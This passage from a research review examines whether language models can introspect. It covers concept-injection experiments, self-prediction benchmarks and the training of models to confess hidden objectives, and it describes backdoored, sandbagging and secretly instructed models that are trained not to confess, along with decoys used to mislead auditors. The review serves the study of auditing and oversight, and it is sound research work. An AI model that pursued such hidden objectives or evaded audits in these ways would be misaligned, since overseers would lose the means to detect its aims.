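But the questions that Song and colleagues quote are about English, not about the model. Someone who asks which sentence is better English wants the model's best judgement, and a good answer might disregard which sentence the model would be more likely to produce. People who say "ain't" every day may still tell a linguist that it is incorrect. The experiment therefore shows that models do not use their own probabilities when judging grammar. It does not show whether they could use them if asked about themselves, which is closer to what Binder and colleagues tested.

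### Self-prediction without training

Naphade and colleagues returned to questions about the model's own behaviour, but without training the models for the task. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four kinds of task, with 796 items in the version they used:

- The model predicts a particular word of its response, from the first to the tenth, without writing the response.
- It predicts how it would resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length.
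- It sees a response it gave earlier and picks out which of five similar questions produced it.
- It writes ten indirect clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the same model guesses the word.

On average, the models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. The difference was statistically significant but not overwhelming (p = 0.02). Nearly every model scored above 90 per cent on the secret-word task, which left little room for an advantage. Scores for predicting a word ranged from about 38 to 60 per cent, which left more room.

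The outsiders in this test were much weaker than Binder's because they had seen no examples of the target's behaviour and could do little more than answer as they would themselves. Naphade and colleagues also chose tasks on which different models give very different responses, so that no model could succeed by recalling a standard answer, but this choice makes other models worse predictors. The results are what one would expect if models had no privileged access and merely resembled themselves more than other models do, which is Song's objection.

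The dilemmas allow a comparison without an outsider. Naphade and colleagues first had GPT-5.2 reason about each dilemma ten times to measure how often it chose each action. They then asked it, without reasoning, either to choose an action or to predict what it would choose after reasoning. The predictions matched the choices it made after reasoning much more closely than its immediate choices did. The researchers say this "definitively shows" that models have latent access to their own longer-term behaviour.

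That claim is too strong. Asking the model to predict a considered choice may make it consider the dilemma more carefully, and so reach the answer that careful reasoning favours. The researchers' study of another model, Qwen3-32B, gives this explanation some support. When that model predicted its choice, one of its later layers drew on a wider spread of words in the dilemma than when it chose immediately, and they conjecture that this leads to a more careful analysis. They could have tested this explanation by asking the model what a thoughtful person would choose. If that question worked equally well, the model would not have needed any knowledge of itself.

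### Whether the tasks or the standards explain the disagreement

The three studies differ in both respects:

| | Question | Training in self-prediction | Outsider | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | What would you answer? | yes | A different model trained on the target's behaviour | yes, for short answers |
| Song and colleagues | Which is better English? | no | Other models, including near twins | no |
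| Naphade and colleagues | What would you answer, or what led to this response? | no | Different models with no data on the target | yes |

Different standards are enough to explain why Introspect-Bench and Song's experiments support opposite conclusions. Neither trained the models to predict themselves, but only Song and colleagues corrected for the fact that a model resembles itself more than other models do. Until someone applies the same correction to Introspect-Bench, its results are weak evidence of privileged access.

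Binder and Song disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, and most of the difference comes from the tasks they used. Both studies found little self-knowledge in ordinary models, as Binder's models were also poor at predicting themselves before training. Binder and colleagues then found that training can teach a model to answer questions about its own output, a type of question that Song and colleagues did not ask.

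Similarity could still explain part of Binder's result. If a model predicts its own behaviour by simulating itself, a near twin could also simulate itself and reach almost the same prediction. The experiment with changed behaviour is some evidence against this, because the altered GPT-4o was close to a twin of its earlier self and still predicted its own new answers better than the old ones. A direct test would train two near twins to predict the behaviour of one of them, then compare their accuracy on questions where the two behave differently. None of the three studies did this.

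In the Binder result most relevant to discovering an objective, Llama predicted its own behaviour no better than another model did. The researchers trained models to predict whether they would change an answer when a user asked, "Are you sure?" Changing the answer reflects a tendency to please the user, which is much closer to an objective than the second letter of a word is. Llama predicted its own reaction correctly in 74.5 per cent of cases, against 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-4o, with the same training, predicted Llama's reaction correctly in 76.5 per cent.

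## Changing an internal state to see whether the report changes

Comparing a model with an outsider shows whether the model's answer adds anything, but not where the answer came from. To find that out, researchers can change one of the model's internal states, leave the text it reads exactly as it was, and ask again. If the report changes to match the new state, it depends on that state. Lindsey calls the method concept injection: adding the activation pattern of a known concept to a running network to see whether the network reports it. With "bread" as the concept, it works like this:

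1. The researchers give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and save the activation at one layer, on the last token before its answer.
2. They do the same with many other words, average the results, and subtract the average from the activation for bread. The difference, v, is roughly the part of the activation that is specific to bread.
3. In a new conversation, they tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in half of the trials. They ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
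4. While the model reads the question and answers it, they add v to its activations at a chosen layer: h′ = h + αv. Here h is the activation the model would otherwise have had, and α is the strength of the injection.
5. They repeat the conversation without adding anything.

Trials without an injection are necessary because a model that always said yes would seem to detect every injection. Models trained only to predict text, with no later training as assistants, often claim to detect an injection, and do so about as often when there isn't one.

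### Lindsey's experiments with Claude

Lindsey tested whether nine Claude models could detect injected concepts, using 50 randomly chosen words. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the word, and correctly named the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the publicly released models claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one.

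The order of the answer matters because a model can read its own output. After an injection of "amphitheaters" in a late layer, one model first denied any injected thought, then described a normal mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and then changed its answer to yes. It could have worked out what had happened by reading that description. A yes at the start of the answer can't have come from this kind of inference, because the model hasn't written anything it could read yet.

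Most trials failed. The model usually answered that it detected no injected thought, sometimes in words the injection had plainly affected: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections made the model ramble about the injected concept without remarking on anything unusual, and the strongest produced garbled text.

An injection might make the model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. A model injected with the concept of bread might also say yes because doing so let it talk about bread, so Lindsey changed the prompt to let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected injections in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

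The successful reports also contain claims that nobody can check. In one, Opus 4.1 compared the injection to someone turning on a light in a dark room full of tools. The experiment supports the model's claim that it detected an injection and its naming of the concept, but not its description of how the injection felt.

Lindsey ran these tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and several of the later studies used even older open models, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. The two most capable models he tested did best, but among the others, more capable models did not reliably do better. The success rates are therefore weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

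### A planted intention

In another of Lindsey's experiments, models had to judge whether they had meant to say something. He showed a model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but wrote the answer himself on the model's side of the conversation, using a random word such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Models usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

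Lindsey then repeated the conversation but injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, before the word appeared. Opus 4.1 disowned the word much less often, and sometimes invented a reason why it had thought of bread. Injecting the pattern after the word had appeared did not have this effect. He also injected patterns for unrelated words, to rule out that any disturbance would have the same effect.

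The model therefore used its earlier activations to decide whether a word was its own, rather than only rereading the conversation and working out what it would have said. The experiment worked best at a layer slightly over halfway through the network. The layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect here, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

The model's claim that it meant to say "bread" depends on an internal state and is still false, because Lindsey chose the word. Grounding therefore doesn't guarantee that a report is true. The "intention" is also short-lived, little more than a prediction of the next word. A model could track such predictions without any record of what it pursues across many conversations.

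### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Lindsey's 20 per cent counts only trials in which the model both detected the injection and named the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) measured detection and naming separately in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts, at many layers and injection strengths.

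| | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection, at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the concept, at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms in untouched trials | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong names that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The models' wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concepts. If a model had partial access to a concept, its wrong guesses should be related to it, such as "cake" for "bread". Instead, they tended to be common, pleasant, concrete words, and "apple" was the most frequent in both models. Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97 per cent when simply asked to name a word, so it may have been giving its default answer.

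Even when a model names the injected concept correctly, it may not have recognised it. The injection usually continues while the model writes its answer, so the injection can supply the word directly, as in Lindsey's example of "love". When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen named the concept far less often. In another test, they replaced the model's earlier "Ok" with the concept word, such as "Bread", so that the model appeared to have said it for no reason. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points, but its detection rate by at most 11.4.

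They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then use other means to guess what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people may notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up the details.

The detection rates overstate how often models detect injected thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald also asked whether a researcher had injected a thought into a different model, to which the correct answer was no. At many layers, injection produced as many yeses to this question as to the one about the model itself. Other layers passed this check, but even at one of them Qwen sometimes agreed to absurd suggestions when the injection was strong. It claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29 per cent of trials, and said yes in 16.3 per cent when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At these layers it said yes more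 often to the question about itself, so some of the detection is genuine, but considerably less than the 53.9 per cent rate suggests.

### Where the "no" comes from

When a model denies an injection, some of its activations may still favour a yes. For trials in which the models said no, Lederman and Mahowald treated the activations at each layer as if they were the network's final output. In the middle layers, the probability of yes relative to no was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection. The effect faded in the last layers.

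Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced a mechanism that would explain this, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. In the layers just after the injection, some features, called evidence carriers, respond to various kinds of disturbance. Later features, called gates, push the output towards "no" by default. When the evidence carriers suppress the gates strongly enough, the model outputs "yes". Different concepts activate different carriers, but these act on a common set of gates. Naming the concept relies on largely separate parts of the model in later layers, which fits the gap between detection and naming.

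Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model often detected and injected the difference between them in both directions. The model detected both injections in 23.3 per cent of pairs. Detection therefore involves more than a single pattern that means "say yes", because otherwise adding a pattern and subtracting it could not both lead to detection.

OLMo 3.1 32B is useful for finding when in training detection appears, because its developers have published the weights from each stage. After its original training on text, the model often reported injections that had not happened. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, it still could not tell trials with an injection from trials without one. It could first do so after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers by making the preferred answer more probable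 relative to the rejected one.

To find out which part of DPO was responsible, the researchers ran several versions of this training themselves. They scored each model on its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate:

| Training added to the fine-tuned model | Detection minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| Imitating only the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

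A negative score means that the model reported an injection more often when there was none than when there was one. The comparison between good and bad answers seems to matter, but their subject doesn't seem to matter much, since leaving out any one subject made little difference. Nobody had set out to teach the model to detect injections.

Later training can also hide the ability. In learning to refuse certain requests, chatbots often also learn to deny having thoughts or feelings. Removing the activation pattern associated with refusal from Gemma raised its detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3 per cent. Adding a single trained pattern to the network raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts that weren't used to train the pattern, without increasing false alarms.

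A model's default of denying unusual internal states prevents false alarms, but it also suppresses many correct reports. Its "no" is therefore much weaker evidence than the absence of false alarms might suggest. A model asked whether it has a hidden objective may be inclined to say no whether or not it has one.

### Whether an alarm counts as introspection

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that none of this establishes introspection in a strong sense. For that, the answer must depend on something the input alone doesn't reveal, and it must come from an internal state about another internal state, much like Lindsey's metacognitive representation. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever activations grew unusually large would correctly detect many injections without having such a representation.

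Some earlier experiments fail even the condition about the input. In one, by Li Ji-An and colleagues, the model saw short statements such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each with a label calculated from the model's own activations, and had to predict the labels of new statements. Singh and colleagues showed that simple classifiers did as well or better using only the representations of the input words, before the network had processed them in context. When they altered the labels so that these no longer corresponded to the meaning of the statements, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the most common label.

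They found the same problem in a test of whether models can report how they resolve conflicts between what they know and what they read. For example, when a text said that the capital of France was Rome, the model had to predict a label describing the relative strength of the two beliefs in its activations. Llama 3 70B was right 46 per cent of the time. A classifier given only the two names, in this case "France" and "Rome", was right 50 per cent of the time.

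Concept injection avoids this flaw because the text stays the same. But in Lindsey's experiment, the model's state was unusual only in trials with an injection, so a model that detected only unusualness would get the same score as one that detected the injection. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials with no injection, in which an odd prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

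Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original task, detecting a fair share of injections and raising few false alarms. But they also often classed the odd prompts as injections. When Singh and colleagues added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used. They also accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing what caused them, and that training could probably teach models to distinguish injections from manipulated text.

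In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply that a report of a changed internal state is introspective as long as it meets Lindsey's criteria, even if the model made it by detecting an anomaly. They designed a harder task to test whether such reports meet them. The model sees ten labelled words, the researchers inject a pattern at one of them or at none, and the model has to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The researchers take only the first token of the answer, so the model can't use its own output as a clue.

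Three small open models found the right word in 44 to 66 per cent of trials on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the ten words. These figures are higher because Zou and colleagues used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. False alarms were also common in some versions of the test. When the labels were shuffled, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" in as few as 13 per cent of the trials in which its internal state had not been changed.

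The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens into the computation at a later one. A group of 32 heads influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which word it chose. The researchers copied the 32 heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one word, and the later heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models then named the second word in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the first in 3 to 5 per cent. Restoring the 32 heads to their values without an injection made the models answer "none" much more often, even when the later heads still carried the injection's location.

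With random patterns of the same size, the models did worse than chance at finding the affected word, so they weren't just responding to large numbers, as the simplest anomaly detector would. But a more selective detector could still produce these results, and the experiment doesn't show that the model represents the change as a fact about itself.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They injected patterns into one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one they had altered. They also trained a linear probe to read the answer from the model's activations. Early in the model's training on text, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time and the model 11.1 per cent, which is chance. By the end of that training, the probe was right 99.1 per cent of the time and the model 89.6 per cent. Even in an untrained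 network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2 per cent of the time.

So an injection leaves a trace that is easy to find, and a model can learn to use it without any wider access to its own workings. Injecting at layer 6 instead of layer 0 reduced the fully trained model's accuracy to 37.7 per cent.

This model's success without preference training need not conflict with Macar's finding. It only had to say which sentence was different, and was never allowed to answer that none was, while Macar's model had to decide whether anything had happened. Zou and colleagues found separate heads for these two decisions, which suggests how a model could learn one before the other.

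The dispute is partly over what counts as introspection, which an engineer does not need to settle. If a model is given an odd prompt and its output reports an injected thought, the report is wrong about the cause but may be right that the model's state is unusual. Someone trying to find a model's objective would usually care more about what the state contains than about what caused it. The evidence is weakest for reports of content, since the models were much worse at naming concepts than at detecting them.

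### States that affect behaviour but not reports

Most injected concepts, such as bread, have little to do with what a system pursues, so a pattern that changes the system's choices makes a more relevant test. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg reported that some open models contain a "pain direction", an activation pattern that separates descriptions of pain from similar descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. When they added it to specially trained models, the models chose a button described as deleting a user's photographs, another model's weights or their own weights in 50 to 94 per cent of trials, compared with at most 5 per cent without it.

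Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested whether models report this state. He added the pattern while a model carried out a neutral task, then asked in a new turn whether anything had changed. The model could choose pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing. The pattern also altered what the model wrote during the task, so he also asked the same question with that text in view but without adding the pattern. Any difference between the two answers would have to come from the internal state.

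The models in Ferrara's tests almost never named pain. Llama 3.1 8B did best, and in its best condition it named pain in 4 of 120 trials, compared with 3 of the same 120 when it was given only the altered text. Qwen2.5 32B named it in none of 2,880 trials. Ferrara also tried leaving the pattern on while the model answered, since a state that has been switched off may be hard to report. At about the strength used in the original study, the models still named pain in at most 1.9 per cent of trials.

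A probe reading the models' activations just before they answered nevertheless distinguished pain from sadness with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy. The state also had large effects on behaviour. Given a choice between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5 32B deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials under the pain pattern and 16 to 29 per cent under the sadness pattern.

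"Pain" may be the wrong name for this state. When Ferrara had models complete sentences under the pattern, they used words like "guilty" and "ashamed" but no words for physical pain. A wrong name can't explain the whole result, because without the extra training used in the original study, Qwen2.5 32B answered in all 17,640 of its reports that nothing had changed. The models Ferrara tested were much less capable than the best ones in Lindsey's study, and a stronger model might do better. But Ferrara's results show that a state can be easy to read from outside and strongly affect a model's choices, yet still be missing from its reports.

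Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic addressed the difference between reportable and unreportable states in a July 2026 paper, "Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models". Zou and colleagues cite it as characterising which representations a model can put into words. Its title alludes to a theory of the human mind in which a few pieces of information at a time become available to many processes, including speech, while most processing stays local and can't be reported. If language models are similar, an objective could shape a model's choices without becoming available to the processes that produce its answers. The pain pattern behaves as one would expect of such a state.

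Many large models contain hundreds of small sub-networks, called experts, in each layer, and send each token to only a few of them. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, points out that ordinary training never shows a model which experts it used, so the model has no way to learn to report them accurately. Researchers can check the answer to a question such as "Which expert did layer 17 rank highest for this word?", and in one model a guess would be right only once in 256 attempts. The choice of expert is also part of the model's normal operation, unlike an injected thought. Geiping found that models can learn to report some states of this kind if trained to.

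### From injected concepts to learned preferences

None of these experiments injected an objective. The pain pattern comes closer than "bread" because it changes what a model chooses, but the results don't show that it makes a model pursue any particular outcome. In the natural language autoencoder experiment with odd and even numbers, the edit did change an incentive inside Claude Opus 4.6, but this changed the numbers the model chose, not a report of its aim.

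Lindsey cites a closer case, in which Atticus Wang and colleagues had a model learn to take risks through an added activation pattern alone. The model could still describe itself as risk-seeking. This injected tendency is fairly general, but, as with Betley's risk-taking models, the description could be a by-product that doesn't depend on the tendency. A better test would inject several preferences that can't be guessed from common sense and check whether the model reports each one accurately.

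In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated Plunkett's experiment on the random preferences of Macbeth and other characters, using training to instil the preferences. This time they used open models, so they could see which parts of the network produced the choices and which produced the reports.

The reports improved later than the choices. After 1,000 steps of training an adapter on Qwen3 32B, the model's choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the preferences shown in its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The training data contained choices but no reports. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights also learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices, which the researchers can't explain.

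Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter's changes layer by layer and found that the later version stored the preferences five or six layers earlier. They suggest that a preference has to be present early enough for the parts of the network that produce descriptions to use it. To test this, they took a smaller model, Qwen3 14B, which had not learned to report its preferences accurately, and trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports became much more accurate, and it still learned to choose well.

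The researchers then asked whether they could tell accurate reporters from inaccurate ones without reading the reports. For each of 32 new characters, they trained one small extra adapter on top of the step-1,000 adapter and another on top of the step-3,000 adapter, teaching both the character's choices. In every pair, both versions chose well, but only the one built on the step-3,000 adapter reported its preferences accurately.

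For each part of the extra adapter, the researchers estimated how much it contributed to the choices and how much to the reports. This gave two lists of scores, d for decisions and r for reports, which they compared using cosine similarity:

similarity = (d · r) / (‖d‖ ‖r‖)

The result is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions for both tasks, and 0 if no part matters for both. For example, scores of (3, 1) and (6, 2) give 1, while (3, 0) and (0, 2) give 0. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate group, the parts that mattered most for choosing and for reporting were both at layer 38. In the inaccurate group, the parts that mattered most for reporting were also at layer 38, but those for choosing were at layer 49.

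To check that these scores reflected real causes, the researchers switched off all of the adapter except the parts that mattered most for one task, then tested it on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the adapter's effect. This suggests that their choices and reports draw on some of the same stored information, so changing it would alter both. Such reports are better grounded than those of a model that stores one copy of a preference for choosing and another for describing itself.

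Every accurate reporter was built on an adapter with three times as much training as its counterpart, so some of the difference in similarity could come from the extra training rather than from accuracy. The preferences were also simple weighted sums of five attributes, and it isn't clear that the method would work on an objective that nobody can write down.

The score also isn't enough to determine whether a particular model is reliable, since the two groups' scores overlap. Atkinson and colleagues regard a high score as good evidence that a report is accurate, but a low score as only weak evidence that it is inaccurate. They suggest that an accurate adapter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports match its choices without drawing on whatever produces those choices.

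## Training a system to report what it has learned

Training can improve self-reports. Plunkett and colleagues trained models on correct descriptions of some characters' preferences, and the models then described other characters' preferences more accurately. Which kind of training helps depends on why a model's reports are poor. A model may be able to describe what it has learned but not do so, as with the AuditBench models after they were trained not to confess. Or it may lack any connection between what it has learned and the words for it, and then training it to be candid will do little.

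### Owning up to wrong answers

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used a method they call self-report fine-tuning to train GPT-4.1 to admit trivial mistakes, then tested whether it would also admit to hidden objectives. They made two short conversations from each of 385 school-level questions in 12 subjects, one in which the assistant answers correctly and one in which it answers falsely. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. Training on these 770 conversations taught the model to get some questions wrong and to admit it when asked.

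The tests were much longer tasks, of 20 to 150 turns, in which the model had an ordinary job and a hidden objective. In one, its job was to book flights for conference visitors, and its hidden objective was to use only American Airlines, although those flights cost far more. In another, it tutored a student while trying to get their email address. The researchers told it to keep the hidden objective strictly confidential. In control runs it had only the ordinary job.

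Afterwards they interrogated the model. To detect a hidden objective, they used multiple-choice questions, the most direct of which asked whether it had one. They scored the answers with

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where R is the share of runs with a hidden objective in which the model admits to one, and P is the share of its admissions that are true. If R is 0.97 and P is 0.99, for example, the score is 0.98. That was the trained model's average on the direct question, and it confessed falsely in at most 1 per cent of control runs. GPT-4.1 without the training never confessed, so it scored 0. Questions about harm worked less well, partly because an objective such as booking overpriced flights isn't obviously harmful.

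To find out what the objective was, the researchers asked one multiple-choice question followed by three open ones. They divided each objective into three details, and counted a detail as recovered if it came up in at least five of ten repetitions. The trained model revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task, and the untrained model revealed none. The model denied or refused more often when the researchers started with a more open question instead of the multiple-choice one.

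They also gave the model a decoy, an innocent second objective to mention if it revealed that it had an objective. On three of the four tasks, the decoy did not change how many true details the model revealed. A simpler method, which requires no extra training, worked less well against decoys. When the researchers supplied the first words of Claude Sonnet 4's answer, it revealed every detail. With a decoy, it revealed 40 to 48 per cent less on three of the tasks and mentioned the decoy almost every time.

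Li and colleagues varied the training data to find out why learning to admit mistakes about subjects like chemistry made a model more candid about secret instructions. A version trained only on the admissions, with the false answers already written into the conversation, revealed no details on any task. Another experiment used very hard questions that GPT-4.1 reliably got wrong but apparently believed it had got right. Training it to call those answers false had little effect on its candour elsewhere. Training it to call them true, as it apparently believed, had a much larger effect. The training therefore seems to teach a general habit of stating what the model takes to be true.

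The training also made GPT-4.1 less obedient to operators. When user and operator instructions conflicted, it followed the operator in 72 per cent of cases before the training and 61 per cent after. The order to keep the objective secret was an operator instruction, so some of the confessions may reflect this weaker obedience, though Li and colleagues doubt that it was the main cause.

### Objectives that the model could reread

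The researchers had written each hidden objective into the prompt, which was still part of the model's input during the interrogation, so the model could answer "What is your secret objective?" by rereading its instructions. Li and colleagues note that the confessions describe what the model had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded.

One of the researchers' variations shows that the model needed to know little about itself. They had ordinary GPT-4.1 carry out the tasks, then gave the prompts and transcripts to the specially trained version, which had never done them, and questioned it instead. Detection got slightly worse and the recovery of details fell further, but both remained well above what ordinary GPT-4.1 revealed. With a decoy in the prompt, the method was no longer reliable on every task.

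The method works well for making a model willing to report what it has learned. A learned objective is different because it is in the weights and may not be written down anywhere. Li and colleagues warn that their results might not extend to objectives acquired in training, and that a model could learn to pursue one without being able to put it into words.

### A separate reward for confessing

In ordinary work, nobody lists the model's mistakes in advance. If a single score covered both an answer and a confession about it, training would penalise a model for admitting that it had taken a shortcut. In "Training LLMs for honesty via confessions" (December 2025), Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI had the model answer first and then write a confession, and they rewarded the confession for honesty regardless of the answer's score.

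*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a low rate of missed misbehaviour. This rate can count only misbehaviour established by other means, since otherwise nobody would know that a confession had left it out. An honest confession can also omit a fault that the model never identified as one.

Dietz and colleagues object that confession training changes the same weights the model uses for its ordinary work, so it could make the model worse at that work. The drop in obedience that Li and colleagues measured is an example. Dietz and colleagues instead put the honest reporter into an adapter that stays off while the model answers. They then switch it on, add a line such as an instruction to review the answer for misconduct, and have the model write a review that ends in "pass" or "fail". Users never see the review, and neither does the model on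 later turns.

To produce labels for this training, the researchers gave a model the same task under two sets of instructions, one neutral and one that encouraged a fault, for instance by telling the model not to upset the author of an essay it was giving feedback on. A stronger model, which saw both answers and knew which instructions had led to each, wrote the correct review in the first person. Because it could compare the two, its reviews could contain information that someone reading a single answer could not guess. The final dataset had 28,321 examples covering 11 kinds of fault.

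### Describing a change in the weights

Researchers can also take models whose learned behaviour they already know and train them to describe it, without including any information about that behaviour in the prompt. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this on a small scale in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They made 4,760 adapters for an open model, each of which made it favour a different topic, but only when the user's message began with a particular code. With the right code, for example, one model answered a question about artificial intelligence by talking about basketball.

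They then trained one further adapter, A, to work on top of any of these. Its loss was

L(A) = −average of log p(y_i | q, M + Δ_i + A)

M is the original model, Δ_i is the adapter that gives it topic i, q is the question "What topic were you trained on?", and y_i is the correct topic. This training changes only A. Because the question is always the same but the correct topic varies, A can reduce the loss substantially only by making the answer depend on Δ_i.

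On 100 topics that were not in its training data, adapter A's answers for a small Qwen model averaged 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 5. A second model that guessed the topic from answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38, because none of those questions contained the code. The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of the code.

The topic adapter did not work on a different kind of learning. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to state the headline behind a set of invented news stories that a model had learned. On a scale where 1 is the lowest score, this adapter scored 4.22 on headlines and 1.22 on topics, while the topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines. A version trained to report the secret codes that trigger a behaviour got none of 100 right on any of five models. The researchers suggest that a model can reveal a behaviour by starting to perform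 it, but that revealing the trigger requires running a detector backwards to find an input that activates it.

### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, kept this loss but used larger models, many more kinds of behaviour and varied questions. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.3 70B. They built 682 models in eight categories:

| Category | Models | Example |
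|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools on any subject |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
| Backdoors | 100 | Adds errors, but only when asked to fix spelling |
| Heuristics | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Benign roles | 100 | Acts as a safety-minded medical expert |
| Obscured harmful behaviours | 56 | Builds unhealthy dependence, sometimes alongside harmless quirks |
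| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 28 | Gets maths questions right only with a password |

The labels were short first-person descriptions, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead". The researchers removed clues from the examples that implanted the behaviours, for instance by rewriting answers that stated the heuristic.

An adapter trained only to imitate correct descriptions often invents behaviours. To reduce this, Shenoy and colleagues added a stage of direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers and was also used in the concept-injection experiments. They set aside a tenth of the models, let the adapter describe them, and had another model score each description from 1 to 10 for accuracy. A preferred description had to score at least 7 and beat the rejected one by at least 2 points. Other pairs contrasted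 the true description with one of an unrelated behaviour. This stage raised accuracy on familiar kinds of behaviour and on AuditBench.

On AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that were trained not to confess them, an auditing agent with the adapter succeeded in 59 per cent of runs. The next-best method reached 53 per cent, and the best tool that inspects the network's internals reached 44 per cent. The lead over methods that use only the model's text is uncertain, since varied text-continuation prompts reached 58.0 per cent in AuditBench's own tests. The adapter on its own gave a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models, but this is a generous standard when an auditor doesn't know which of many descriptions to believe.

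Another test used nine models that had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher but behave normally in plain English. A second model used the adapter's answers to compile five guesses about each, and at least one guess was right in 57.8 per cent of attempts. In one successful case, the first guess was an invented habit of playing down medical emergencies. The second guess, that the model carries out instructions without questioning their ethics, was right, though the adapter never mentioned the cipher.

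Adapters worked much better on larger models. With an adapter, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights correctly described new behaviours from the training categories 37.7 per cent of the time, compared with 77.3 per cent for one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10 per cent at every size.

More variety in the training models helped much less on AuditBench than on new behaviours of familiar kinds. On the 14-billion-weight model, going from one category to seven raised the rate on those new behaviours from 20.5 to 64.4 per cent. The rate on AuditBench rose from 1.9 to 10.0 per cent with five categories and then stopped rising. The contents of the training set also affected what the adapters tended to report. For Llama, including the benign roles lowered the average rate on a group of misaligned AuditBench models from 40.5 to 25.6 per cent, perhaps because the adapter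 had learned to report good behaviour by default.

In all these tests, someone had added the behaviour to a model, and the adapter's builders also had the model without it. But anything a network optimises as a result of its main training is present before anyone builds variants to train an adapter. To imitate this, Shenoy and colleagues built all their training variants from two AuditBench models and never trained the adapter to report the AuditBench behaviour. One of the models gives glowing feedback to Anthropic's researchers in particular, and the other fakes solutions to impossible programming problems. The adapters reported these existing behaviours in 8 and 10 per cent of answers, compared with 22 and 26 per cent when the researchers added the behaviour after training the adapter. Without an adapter the rate was zero.

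Even eight per cent is surprising, because one would expect the adapter to treat a trait shared by every training model as normal. But on an ordinary base model, many of the adapter's reports falsely described behaviours from its own training set, which Shenoy and colleagues list among their main limitations. An auditor using an adapter to look for the objective of a model straight from its developer would have to pick out a rare true statement from many false ones.

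### Sixteen behaviours but not the objective behind them

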